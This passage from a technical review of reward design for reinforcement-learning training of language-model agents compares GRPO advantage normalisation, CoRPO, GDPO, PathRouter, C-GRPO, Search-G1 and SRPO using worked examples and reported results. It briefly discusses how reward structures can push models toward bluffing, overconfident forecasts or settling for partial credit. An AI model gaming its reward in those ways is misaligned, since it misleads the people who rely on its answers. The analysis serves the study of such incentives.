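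$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \big[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Φ(s₀) is the same for every rollout on a task, but the final potential depends on what the agent did, so it can favour one policy over another. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible end states. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With γ = 1, the worse end state gets a total of 1,000 and the better one gets 110. Setting the potential to zero wherever a rollout ends fixes this. Submitting the six-test program then earns a shaping reward of −0.6, which cancels the 0.6 the agent collected on the way.

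This is why the theorem doesn't cover a fixed bonus for a partly correct final answer. Such a bonus is a final potential that training never subtracts, and it moves the break-even point exactly as p does. The theorem doesn't cover bonuses for particular actions either. *HarnessMDP* (Yi and Song, 2026) restates the theorem for language-model agents and proves that a bonus for an action such as checking one's work can change which policy is best. For example, if an unnecessary check uses up budget and lowers the chance of success from 0.50 to 0.45, a bonus of 0.1 for checking still makes the expected reward higher with the check than without it. Giving a bonus only once per milestone stops an agent from collecting it repeatedly, but it can still change which course of action gets more reward (*When LLM Reward Design Fails*, 2026).

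Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for algorithms that learn by estimating the value of each action, potential-based rewards lead to the same updates as starting from different initial estimates. These rewards therefore give the learner a head start without changing its goal.

Because of this guarantee, potential-based rewards give GRPO little extra signal when a single number scores the whole rollout. If the final potential is zero, the extra rewards add the same constant to every rollout in the group, and subtracting the group average removes it. Four failed attempts again have equal scores. Potential-based rewards can therefore help only if the algorithm credits individual steps.

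### Accepting a small change in the goal

Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, gave up the guarantee deliberately. They trained agents on long tasks, such as rebuilding a retail database from damaged files, for which they had the correct result of every stage. Their untrained 27-billion-parameter model solved only 3.2% of these tasks in single attempts, so a binary reward would often give every rollout in a group the same zero. Their reward is

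$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{pass}] + 0.25\,\Phi(s_T)$$

where the first term is 1 if the agent submits work that passes and 0 otherwise, and Φ(s_T) is the progress in the final state, from 0 to 1. A pass earns 1.25 and a failure at most 0.25. An agent that finishes the work but runs out of space before submitting it also gets 0.25.

Hu and colleagues also tried rewarding the level of progress at every turn instead of the change in progress. More rollouts then ran out of space before submitting, as one would expect if the agent keeps earning reward by staying in a good state. The average benchmark score was 0.29 with either version, so the main drawback was longer rollouts.

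Hu and colleagues' reward ranks every pass above every failure, but they acknowledge that a policy that succeeds only some of the time can still earn more on average by settling for partial progress. The break-even probability of success is highest, at 0.25 / 1.25 or 20%, when an agent has almost finished and a failed attempt at the rest would destroy all its progress. If the agent has made 60% progress and a failed attempt would leave it with 50%, the break-even probability is about 2%. An agent with the untrained model's 3.2% success rate should settle in the first situation and keep trying in the second.

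## How does the training algorithm turn grades into updates?

GRPO compares a handful of rollouts on one task, so the effect of a grade depends on the other grades in the group. Break-even calculations show which behaviour earns the most reward on average, but GRPO does not have access to that average.

Suppose a task gives 0 for a failure, 0.5 for a partly correct answer and 1 for a fully correct one, and the model makes four attempts.

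| Rewards in the group | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.217 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.25 | 0.433 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |
| 0, 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.375 | 0.415 | −0.90, −0.90, +0.30, +1.51 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0.625 | 0.217 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |

The effect of a 0.5 reward on the model depends on the other rollouts in the group. A partly correct answer gets +1.73 when the other three rollouts fail, the same as a fully correct answer would get in its place. It gets +0.30 when the others are two failures and a full success. When three of the four rollouts are partly correct and the fourth is fully correct, each partly correct answer gets −0.58, the same as a complete failure gets in a group with rewards (0, 0, 0, 1).

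As *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) points out, if a group contains only two reward values, the advantages depend only on how many rollouts got each. When a share k of the rollouts got the higher value,

$$A_{\text{high}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-k}{k}}, \qquad A_{\text{low}} = -\sqrt{\frac{k}{1-k}}$$

Dividing the deviation from the mean by the standard deviation cancels the gap between the two rewards, because both quantities are proportional to that gap. In a group of four, a single best rollout gets an advantage of √3, or about 1.73, whether its reward is higher than the others' by 1 or by 0.01.

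This limits what a developer can achieve by making partial credit smaller. In a group with rewards (0, 0, 0.5, 1), cutting partial credit from 0.5 to 0.1 changes the partial answer's advantage from +0.30 to −0.42, but a partial answer grouped with three failures still gets +1.73. Hard tasks produce many groups of this second kind, which could move the policy toward mediocre answers over many updates.

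### Raising the baseline to a correctness threshold

*CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that an incorrect rollout should never get a positive advantage. GRPO gives an incorrect rollout a positive advantage whenever its reward is higher than a low group average.

The simplest remedy is a static baseline. The developer picks a minimum reward that counts as correct, and the algorithm subtracts that number instead of the group mean. Failures then always get negative advantages, but every correct answer gets a positive one, however mediocre it is. CoRPO uses an adaptive baseline instead:

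$$b = \max(R_{\text{min correct}},\ \text{group mean})$$

The table below uses a threshold of 0.6, which falls between the rewards for partly and fully correct answers. Like the CoRPO algorithm, it leaves out the division by the standard deviation. The last row uses the earlier rewards for three slow but correct programs and a fast one.

| Rewards | Group-mean baseline | Static baseline | CoRPO |
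|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0.5 | −0.125 (three times), +0.375 | −0.6 (three times), −0.1 | −0.6 (three times), −0.1 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | −0.25 (three times), +0.75 | −0.6 (three times), +0.4 | −0.6 (three times), +0.4 |
| 0, 0, 0.5, 1 | −0.375, −0.375, +0.125, +0.625 | −0.6, −0.6, −0.1, +0.4 | −0.6, −0.6, −0.1, +0.4 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1 | −0.125 (three times), +0.375 | −0.1 (three times), +0.4 | −0.125 (three times), +0.375 |
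| 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 1 | −0.075 (three times), +0.225 | +0.1 (three times), +0.4 | −0.075 (three times), +0.225 |

Training with CoRPO has two phases. While most groups average below the threshold, the baseline stays fixed and the model mainly learns to avoid failures. Once groups average above the threshold, the group mean becomes the baseline, so each correct answer is judged against the others in its group. Slow programs, which a static baseline would keep reinforcing, then become less likely.

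In a group graded (0, 0, 0, 0.5), CoRPO makes all four rollouts less likely, the partial answer by the least, without reinforcing a better one. If partial answers are a useful step toward full ones, CoRPO discards a signal that GRPO would have used.

Garg and colleagues also argue for a higher baseline on statistical grounds. The mean of a small group falls below the policy's true average about half the time, which makes every advantage in that group too high. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) complicates this argument for binary rewards, because only groups with mixed outcomes produce an update. Suppose the model solves a task 10% of the time. Groups of four with mixed outcomes have an average reward of about 0.29, so the estimated advantage of a correct answer is about 0.71, when its true advantage is 0.9. On hard tasks, mixed groups therefore tend to understate the advantage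 of a correct answer, and raising the baseline adds to the error.

### What CoRPO did in practice

Garg and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, as a verifier. It reads a question with two candidate answers, one right and one wrong, and rates each answer as −2, −1, 1 or 2. The reward depends on how the two ratings compare.

| Rating of the right answer | Reward |
|---|---|
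| 3 or 4 points higher | 1 |
| 1 or 2 points higher | 0.5 |
| Equal, or up to 2 points lower | −1 |
| 3 or 4 points lower | −2 |

In one example, the model preferred the wrong answer and got a reward of −1, but its group averaged −1.125. GRPO gave this mistake an advantage of +0.125. CoRPO, with its threshold set at 0, would have given it −1. In one batch from early in GRPO training, 18% of rollouts failed but still had a positive advantage.

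One set of models trained on 4,890 coding examples and another on 3,507 mathematics examples, and each was tested on both subjects. Pass@16 is the percentage of questions the model got right at least once in 16 attempts, and mean@16 is its average accuracy over those attempts. Each cell gives GRPO first and CoRPO second.

| Training set | Difficulty | Same subject, mean@16 | Same subject, pass@16 | Other subject, mean@16 | Other subject, pass@16 |
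|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | All | 67.1 / 65.5 | 87.8 / 87.2 | 60.2 / 61.7 | 88.8 / 90.1 |
| Coding | Easy | 95.8 / 94.6 | 100 / 100 | 94.5 / 97.3 | 100 / 100 |
| Coding | Medium | 93.1 / 88.8 | 100 / 100 | 78.2 / 82.3 | 100 / 100 |
| Coding | Hard | 53.4 / 52.4 | 81.7 / 80.9 | 35.7 / 35.9 | 78.8 / 81.2 |
| Mathematics | All | 63.0 / 61.5 | 89.3 / 88.4 | 47.0 / 47.2 | 83.4 / 83.9 |
| Mathematics | Easy | 95.3 / 93.8 | 100 / 100 | 90.1 / 88.9 | 100 / 100 |
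| Mathematics | Medium | 75.2 / 79.1 | 91.9 / 97.3 | 62.5 / 67.2 | 96.6 / 100 |
| Mathematics | Hard | 41.1 / 37.8 | 82.5 / 78.8 | 31.3 / 30.9 | 75.6 / 75.6 |

Overall, the CoRPO models did slightly worse on the subject they were trained on and slightly better on the other one, which Garg and colleagues interpret as better generalisation. But the differences are very small. The test sets have only 196 coding questions and 157 mathematics questions, so the gain from 88.8% to 90.1% is about two questions. Both sets of models also learned only to compare two answers, so the results may not carry over to models that write solutions or use tools.

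Switching from an earlier version's 0-to-10 scale to the coarser four ratings made a bigger difference. CoRPO's mean@16 rose from 37% to 56% on the training subject and from 50% to 53% on the other. Pass@16 fell from 85% to 83% on the training subject and stayed at 82% on the other. Garg and colleagues suggest that small amounts of partial credit had made the updates too weak. That would fit an algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, since small gaps between rewards then stay small. But the switch also changed what the model had to write, and choosing between four ratings may be easier, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a coarser reward.

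### When negative advantages dominate

CoRPO is designed to rely on penalties. Early in training, positive advantages contributed about 0.3 times as much to the loss as negative ones, whereas the two contributed about equally with GRPO. Evidence from search agents suggests that this imbalance could be risky if it lasted.

In *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained search agents with GRPO. The reward was token F1, given only if the output had the right format. Negative advantages outweighed positive ones for almost all of training. GRPO advantages add up to zero across the rollouts in a group, but each token receives its rollout's advantage, so long failures can outweigh short successes. With Qwen2.5-7B, average reward collapsed after 58 of 205 steps, and the output turned into garbled text and repeated words. Wu and colleagues hypothesize that training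 kept pushing the model away from fluent text that happened to end in a wrong answer, with too few positive examples to counteract this.

Many of the penalties also went to good steps, because even a useful search gets a penalty if the final answer is poor. Wu and colleagues counted a penalised search as likely correct if every document it returned also appeared in a successful rollout on the same question. By that measure, 43.97% of the penalised steps were likely correct. Human raters judged 89% of a sample of these steps helpful, so the measure is reasonable, though crude.

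CalibAdv shrinks the penalty on a search in proportion to the share of its documents that successful rollouts also found. At the final answer, it scales up the positive advantages until their total size matches that of the negative ones. It also puts the marker that opens the model's reasoning into the prompt, because good and bad rollouts share that marker and training was both raising and lowering its probability.

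| Training method, Qwen2.5-7B | Average F1 on seven benchmarks | Nearly nonsensical outputs |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 49.15 | Training collapsed |
| Marker moved to the prompt | 52.63 | 7.37% |
| Smaller penalties for useful searches added | 56.25 | 6.66% |
| Rebalanced final answers added | 56.70 | 0% |

Rebalancing barely changed F1 but eliminated the nonsensical output. On a smaller model, an exact balance worked best. Training eventually collapsed with weaker positive advantages, and the model explored less with stronger ones. Halving every penalty on a search step gave 55.1 F1, so much of the benefit may come from milder penalties in general rather than from identifying the useful searches.

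These results don't refute CoRPO, because its verifier makes one judgment per rollout and doesn't search. The imbalance in CoRPO also faded as the model improved, and the share of samples whose baseline was the group mean rose from 30% to 80%. A search agent that keeps failing would stay in CoRPO's penalty phase much longer.

### Dropping the division by the standard deviation

Several developers who use judges subtract the average but don't divide by the standard deviation. In *Long-MDR*, Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a research agent with a judge that scores answers from 0 to 1 and sometimes gives the same answer slightly different scores. From each rollout's score, they subtract the average score of the others in its group. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves that this is the same as subtracting the group mean, apart from a constant factor.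 Two rollouts with scores of 0.80 and 0.30 get advantages of +0.50 and −0.50, and two that differ by 0.02 get +0.02 and −0.02. GRPO would give +1 and −1 in both cases, even if the gap of 0.02 were only judge error. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) also skip the division for rewards that combine rubrics, an overall rating and automatic checks.

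Leaving out the division doesn't correct the judge's errors. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) examines how often the advantage has the right sign for a response whose true quality is one standard deviation from the group mean. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the sign in a group of four is right about 88% of the time when the judge's error is as large as the true spread, and about 72% when it is twice as large. These probabilities are the same with or without the division, but leaving it out changes the size of the mistaken update when the answers are nearly equal.

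Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested the division on agents doing household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. The agents got 10 for success and 0 for failure, and Wang added a small reward for improvement in how accurately they predicted their next observation. This reward could add or subtract at most 0.1 over an episode. When every rollout in a group failed, their rewards differed only in the prediction reward and a small penalty for invalid actions, and GRPO scaled the tiny prediction rewards up to full size. Reducing the weight on the prediction reward from 0.1 to 0.03 or 0.01 didn't help, because the division cancels the weight. At all three weights, the success rate fell to 1% or less. In the collapsed runs, the agents predicted their observations perfectly but never finished a task.

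Removing the division but keeping the prediction reward raised success to 51.6%, compared with 49.5% for ordinary GRPO without the prediction reward. An agent trained with neither the division nor the prediction reward reached 52.6%. So without the division, the prediction reward did no harm, but it didn't help either.

The division can reverse the result of a break-even calculation. Suppose an agent can fully solve 30% of its tasks, always fails on the rest, and can't tell them apart in advance. A safe partial answer earns 0.2. Attempting the full answer is better because it earns 0.3 on average. Now suppose two of four rollouts attempt the full answer and two give the partial one.

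| Task | Rewards: attempts / safe answers | Attempt's advantage with division | Without division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable (30%) | 1, 1 / 0.2, 0.2 | +1 | +0.4 |
| Unsolvable (70%) | 0, 0 / 0.2, 0.2 | −1 | −0.1 |
| Average | | −0.4 | +0.05 |

With the division, training favours the safe answer, even though it earns less. Training favours the attempt only if the agent can solve more than half of the tasks, whether the partial credit for the safe answer is 0.01 or 0.99. *Honesty Is a Race* predicts a related shift for models that can bluff. With the division, training should start to favour attempting near the point where a valid attempt and a bluff earn the same reward, even though some attempts fail.

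*AlphaBet* (2026) trains agents to give probabilities for future events, using scoring rules under which an honest probability has the best expected score. For events that happen 70% of the time, a forecast of 100% beats an honest 70% on seven questions out of ten, but loses by much more on the other three. The division hides how large those losses are while preserving how often the forecast wins, so it rewards overconfidence. In matched runs with two scoring rules, forecasts trained with the division became steadily worse on both, mainly because the probabilities were too extreme, while the accuracy of the top choice barely changed.

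There is also evidence for dividing by the standard deviation. Ge (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, interprets the division as a way of adapting the size of the update to each task. In Ge's experiments, it improved results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but the difference at 7 billion was not statistically significant. With binary rewards the division does little harm, since the standard deviation stays within a narrow range in small groups. Li and colleagues, whose fractional rewards came from several people's film choices, also tried dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which doesn't magnify near-ties in a single group. Training stayed stable, but dividing within each group still gave better results on their 2-billion-parameter model. The case against the division is therefore strongest for graded rewards whose small differences are noisy or unimportant.

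### Normalising several rewards separately

A grade is often a sum of rewards for criteria such as correctness, format and length. Suppose two rollouts are scored on two binary criteria, and one rollout meets neither. GRPO normalises the summed reward, so the other rollout gets an advantage of +1 whether it meets one criterion or both. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) normalises each reward within the group before adding them, so the other rollout gets +1 for meeting one criterion and +2 for meeting both. It then rescales the advantages across the whole batch.

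Separate normalisation doesn't recover every lost distinction. Liu and colleagues give the example of three rollouts that score (1, 1, 0) on one criterion and (0, 0, 1) on the other. Each rollout totals 1, so GRPO gives all three zero advantage. GDPO gives them non-zero advantages on each criterion, but the two sets are exact opposites, so with equal weights they also add up to zero.

In Liu and colleagues' tool-calling experiment, the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward was 0 or 1. The table shows averages over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

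| Training | Tool-calling accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.26% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |

Here, dropping the division severely hurt the model's formatting, probably because the format reward was small compared with the correctness reward. When rollouts in a group tie on correctness, the division scales up their difference in format reward to the size a difference in correctness would have, and the model learns the format from those groups. The same scaling ruined Wang's agents. Whether it helps seems to depend on whether the small reward is for something the developer wants.

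GDPO's advantage is less clear elsewhere. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) compared it with GRPO on a code reward with seven parts, including separate credit for valid syntax, compiling, running and passing every test. The two methods had almost the same average accuracy on four benchmarks for three of the four model sizes, and GDPO was 1.6 points ahead on the largest, a 7-billion-parameter model. The paper's new method did better than both at every size. It adds the rewards as GRPO does, but divides by a number based on how the parts correlate, so that a part with a large numerical range doesn't dominate the division. When Wang normalised the prediction reward separately, the agents no longer collapsed, but they still did worse than agents without that reward.

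*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) criticises GDPO as another implicit way of weighting rewards, which lets conflicting goals interfere with each other. Liu and colleagues' own mathematics experiments show that such conflicts are hard to resolve by adjusting weights. They rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for correct answers and for keeping responses under 4,000 tokens. The length reward was much easier to obtain, and cutting its weight from 1 to 0.5 barely changed how many responses exceeded the limit. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. With GDPO, this change raised accuracy on the AIME competition problems from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of responses over the limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. With GRPO, it raised accuracy from 50.2% to 53.3% and put 29.2% of responses over the limit.

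## How are an agent's attempts sorted into classes that are trained differently?

A simple method is to sort rollouts as correct or incorrect and give a length reward only to the correct ones, as Liu and colleagues did. Other methods use the class to change the size of the update or to choose a different kind of training signal.

### Scaling the update by class

A search agent can answer correctly from memory after a useless search, or find the right evidence and still answer wrongly. Rewarding only the answer reinforces the first attempt and penalises the second. PathRouter, the four-category method of Wang and colleagues, also takes the evidence into account. Its agent searches a graph of entities and relations, and the dataset lists the gold passages that support each answer.

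PathRouter computes two scores for each rollout. The answer score is 1 if the answer matches the reference exactly or has a token F1 of at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The evidence score is

$$P = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \mathrm{F1}(\text{retrieved text},\, s)$$

where S is the set of gold passages and the retrieved text is everything the agent found during the rollout. Evidence counts as good if P is at least 0.1. Each of the four classes has a weight, and the algorithm multiplies the rollout's GRPO advantage by it.

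The table shows a group with one rollout from each class. The reward is the answer's F1 plus half of P, where P is 0.30 for good evidence and 0.04 for poor evidence. This formula leaves out some bonuses and penalties for search habits.

| Answer | Evidence | Reward | Advantage | Weight | Weighted advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Good | 1.15 | +1.12 | 1.0 | +1.12 |
| Correct | Poor | 1.02 | +0.86 | 0.5 | +0.43 |
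| Wrong | Good | 0.15 | −0.86 | 0.3 | −0.26 |
| Wrong | Poor | 0.02 | −1.12 | 1.0 | −1.12 |

The weights are never negative, so they change the size of an update but not its sign. Training still makes the correct answer with poor evidence more likely and the wrong answer with good evidence less likely, but by less.

The weights can also work against their purpose. Suppose three rollouts fail with poor evidence and a fourth fails with good evidence. The fourth has the highest reward and an advantage of +1.73. Its weight of 0.3, meant to protect good searches from large penalties, reduces that advantage to +0.52. The weight therefore weakens the encouragement to search well on questions the agent can't yet answer.

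A weight also doesn't identify which search should change. For rollouts with poor evidence, Wang and colleagues add a teacher, a frozen copy of the original model with the gold passages in its prompt. The teacher computes next-token probabilities at each position in the agent's rollout. Training moves the agent's probabilities toward the teacher's in the reasoning and search queries, but not in the final answer.

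With a 7-billion-parameter model, PathRouter averaged an F1 of 62.74 on six question-answering benchmarks, compared with 57.82 for Graph-R1, an earlier graph-searching agent trained mainly on answer rewards. PathRouter scored 60.36 without the teacher, so the teacher accounts for about half of the gain. With models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, the teacher made almost no difference, and PathRouter without the teacher scored three to four points higher than Graph-R1.

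The remaining gain can't all come from the weights, because PathRouter also uses a different reward. Average results for the 7-billion-parameter model in ablations on four of the benchmarks give a better idea of what the weights contribute.

| Version | Answer F1 | Evidence overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Full PathRouter | 62.3 | 50.5 |
| Every weight set to 1 | 59.4 | 46.5 |
| Classes based on the answer only | 60.3 | 46.3 |
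| Classes based on the evidence only | 59.6 | 47.7 |
| No teacher | 59.1 | 50.5 |
| No evidence score in the reward | 61.6 | 44.9 |
| No bonus for repeated searching | 37.3 | 21.5 |

Setting every weight to 1 lowered F1 by 2.9 points, and sorting by only one of the two scores recovered less than a third of that loss, so the weights seem useful. The bonus for repeated searching, which adds 0.2 when the agent searches over several turns and answers correctly, mattered far more. Without it, agents searched about once per question.

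### Paying a bonus only for correct answers

That bonus is an example of gating, since a wrong answer can't receive it. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, made gating central to their reward for web-search agents. They trained the agents on synthetic questions that combine several clues. For example, a question might ask for a novel whose author studied under a Nobel-winning chemist. An agent could guess the novel correctly from one clue without checking the others, and it would still get the full reward if only the answer were scored.

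To reward fuller checking, a language model first splits each question into single facts. A judge model then looks for those facts in the agent's final response. A fact counts only if it meets three conditions:

- the response names the people or things involved
- the cited web pages support the fact
- other supported facts connect it to the answer

The last condition rules out a well-documented chemist who never taught the author. The rubric score is the share of facts that count. Zhang and colleagues checked 164 of the judge's decisions by hand and found that 95.1% were right.

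Their method, C-GRPO, combines the two rewards as

$$R = (1-\alpha)\,O + \alpha\, O\, \hat{R}$$

where O is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and R̂ is the rubric score divided by the highest rubric score in the group. The O in the second term is the gate. With α = 0.3, a wrong answer gets 0, a correct answer with no rubric credit gets 0.7, and a correct answer with the best rubric score in the group gets 1.0. If every rollout is correct, the reward can still favour the better-supported ones, whereas a binary reward would give no update. If every rollout is wrong, neither reward gives an update.

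The table shows the average accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter model on four search benchmarks, with room for 128,000 tokens.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 30.3% |
| Answer reward only (α = 0) | 28.7% |
| C-GRPO, α = 0.1 | 30.8% |
| C-GRPO, α = 0.3 | 36.6% |
| C-GRPO, α = 0.5 | 32.4% |
| α = 0.3, without the connection check | 31.9% |
| α = 0.3, rubric credit for wrong answers too | 27.1% |

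At 64,000 tokens, the limit during training, the answer-only reward did raise accuracy from 22.8% to 27.8%, but C-GRPO reached 32.8%. With a 30-billion-parameter model at 128,000 tokens, C-GRPO reached 43.0% and the answer-only reward reached 37.0%. Agents trained with C-GRPO also checked more facts. On questions that all the 30-billion-parameter agents solved, C-GRPO's responses contained 5.2 facts that met all three conditions, out of about 10, compared with 4.0 for the answer-only agent.

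Removing the gate was worse than having no rubric. Zhang and colleagues explain that, without the gate, some wrong rollouts get positive advantages when a group has few correct ones, which is common early in training. CoRPO's higher baseline addresses this problem.

But rewarding wrong answers isn't always so harmful. Zhang and colleagues also tested E-GRPO, which gives a wrong answer credit for the share of the question's hidden people and things that the agent found. The smaller model trained this way scored 30.5% at 128,000 tokens, slightly above its score with the answer-only reward. The rubric may have done more harm because it gives credit for any well-supported chain, even one about the wrong person, whereas E-GRPO checks the agent's findings against a list of the right ones.

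The gate ignores useful work in failed attempts. Suppose two rollouts in a group of four are correct and establish 2 and 4 of a question's 10 facts. A third establishes 8 facts but gives the wrong final answer, and a fourth finds nothing. The correct rollouts get rewards of about 0.78 and 0.85, and both wrong ones get 0. Both wrong rollouts therefore have an advantage of about −1.00, so training discourages the search that established 8 facts as strongly as the one that found nothing. This loss could be large for search agents, since many of the searches that Wu and colleagues' training penalised were probably useful.

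### Other conditions for a bonus

More searching isn't always better, so *Search-G1* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adds a second condition that depends on whether the model needed to search at all.

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Invalid output | −0.1 |
| Wrong answer | 0.05 |
| Correct after searching | 1 + 0.6dn, minus 0.02 for more than one search |
| Correct without searching | 1 + 0.5b |

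Here b is the estimated probability that the model can answer without searching, n = 1 − b is its need to search, and d is the estimated probability that the answer would change without the retrieved text. With d = 0.9, a correct answer to an unfamiliar question (b = 0.2) gets a reward of 1.43 after one search and 1.10 without searching. For a familiar question (b = 0.9), the rewards are 1.05 after one search and 1.45 without searching.

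Small classifiers produce these estimates from the model's internal activations, so scoring a rollout requires neither gold passages nor a judge. To train the classifiers, Cheng and colleagues have the model answer 300 questions without search and then repeat its searched answers with the retrieved text deleted. They refit the classifiers about every 25 updates because the estimates go out of date. By checkpoint 150 with a 3-billion-parameter model, the classifier for d had an AUC of 0.88 with refitting and 0.59 without it, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

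When the formula left out the need to search, searches per question on one benchmark rose from 2.81 to 3.12, and accuracy fell from 36.8% to 34.7%. These are averages over four training runs with the smaller model.

GRPO can undo both conditions in some groups. Cheng and colleagues prove that n has practically no effect when every rollout is correct and made the same number of searches. All the bonuses then contain the same n, which cancels when GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Training still favours the rollouts that relied most on the retrieved text, even if the model is 99% likely to know the answer, which limits the bonus to at most 0.006.

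As with other graded rewards, wrong answers can get positive advantages when no rollout is correct. If four rollouts in a group of five are wrong and the fifth is invalid, each wrong one gets an advantage of about +0.45.

*ReCal*, which trains a model to choose which other language models to consult, always rewards the answer's F1. Only when the F1 exceeds a threshold are there also rewards for correct formatting, economical and balanced use of the outside models, and the quality of their replies. Like GDPO, it computes a separate advantage for each reward. If only one rollout in a group passes the threshold, even its smallest extra rewards produce advantages as large as those from large rewards, so a tiny improvement in the answer can change the update substantially.

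ReCal's ablations suggest that the gate itself contributed little, about one percentage point of average accuracy on seven benchmarks. The full method averaged 48.1%. Removing the separate advantages lowered this to 43.0%, and also removing the gated reward structure lowered it to 41.8%.

A gate can also be too loose. Gong, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Guided by Trajectories*, give a bonus for good tool use whenever the answer's F1 is above 0. An answer that shares just one word with the reference answer therefore qualifies, although they describe the bonus as restricted to correct answers.

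### Sending wrong attempts to a different training signal

An algorithm can try to correct the part of a failed attempt that went wrong, instead of penalising the whole attempt. *Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this with SRPO, a method that chooses the training signal for each rollout.

| Rollout | Another rollout in the group is correct | Training signal |
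|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes or no | GRPO |
| Wrong | Yes | Self-distillation |
| Wrong | No | GRPO |

In self-distillation, the teacher is a slowly updated copy of the model, prompted with the question and a correct solution from the same group. Like PathRouter's teacher, it scores the failed attempt token by token instead of writing a new answer. Training moves the model, which is given only the question, toward the teacher's probabilities.

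Suppose an attempt at a chemistry problem is correct until it divides by the wrong molar mass. The teacher has the correct solution in its prompt, so it should give the wrong number a low probability and the right one a high probability. The probabilities of the correct steps before the error should change little. GRPO would instead give every token in the attempt the same negative advantage.

With a 0/1 reward, SRPO never uses negative advantages. In a group with both correct and wrong rollouts, every wrong rollout goes to self-distillation and every correct one has a positive advantage. In a group where every rollout is wrong, SRPO falls back to GRPO, but the advantages are all zero, so the model still learns nothing from the hardest questions.

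An earlier method, SDPO, applies self-distillation to both correct and incorrect rollouts. Li and colleagues argue that distilling the correct ones needlessly pushes the model from one correct solution toward another. In their chemistry experiment, distilling only the incorrect rollouts kept most of SDPO's benefit, while distilling only the correct ones made the model worse and training unstable.

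The teacher's predictions also become less certain as training goes on, so SRPO gives each token a weight proportional to $e^{-H}$, where H is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the teacher's prediction. A token with H = 0.1 counts about 6.7 times as much as one with H = 2.

Li and colleagues tested the methods on four sets of multiple-choice science questions and one set of tool-use tasks. The table shows the best average accuracy an 8-billion-parameter model reached within one hour and within ten hours of training.

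| Training | 1 hour | 10 hours |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 61.8% | 74.0% |
| SDPO | 64.8% | 71.1% |
| Both signals mixed for every rollout | 67.2% | 72.3% |
| SRPO without the uncertainty weights | 66.5% | 75.6% |
| SRPO | 66.9% | 77.4% |

The comparison with mixing is the most useful for judging sorting, because both methods use the same two signals. Mixing was slightly ahead after one hour, but sorting was 3.3 points ahead after ten. However, Li and colleagues report only one mixing ratio, and they take the best test result within each period, which inflates every method's score. Two of the test sets have only 50 and 68 questions.

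Before reinforcement learning begins, Gong and colleagues sort attempts into high-quality, correct but low-quality, and wrong, and have another language model rewrite the last two kinds. The successful rewrites become examples for supervised training. Each rewrite, paired with its original, also helps train the reward model that later scores tool use. The agent can therefore learn from a question it never answered correctly, which SRPO doesn't allow, but only if the other model can fix the attempt.

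### Requirements and thresholds

All of these methods need reference answers. Their other requirements differ, as does what happens to a wrong attempt that contains useful work.

| Method | Other requirements | Counts as correct | Wrong but useful attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathRouter | Gold passages | Exact match, or F1 of at least 0.5 | Update shrinks to 30% |
| C-GRPO | List of facts and a judge | Judge accepts the answer | Same reward as any other failure |
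| Search-G1 | Regularly refitted classifiers | Exact match | Same reward as any other valid failure |
| *ReCal* | Records of which models it has called | F1 above a chosen threshold | Credit for the answer's F1 only |
| SRPO | A correct rollout in the same group | Reward of at least 0.5 | Token-by-token correction |

Sorting can treat two nearly equal attempts very differently. If the reference is "New York City", Search-G1 scores the answer "New York" at 0.05, although it may be adequate, and the full name at 0.98 or more. A looser threshold can let wrong answers through. PathRouter would accept "Oxford University" for "Leiden University", because its F1 of exactly 0.5 meets the threshold.

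SRPO would have a further problem with graded rewards. An answer with a reward of 0.5 would count as correct, and the teacher could receive it as the "correct solution" for fixing an answer that scored 0.49. Multiple-choice questions avoid this because they have no partly correct answers.

PathRouter's evidence threshold of 0.1 is harder to interpret because P depends on how much text the agent retrieves. Suppose the agent finds all of a gold passage that has 50 distinct words. If the retrieved text has 500 distinct words in total, the F1 for that passage is 0.18, and the evidence counts as good. If it has 1,000, the F1 is 0.095, and the evidence counts as poor.

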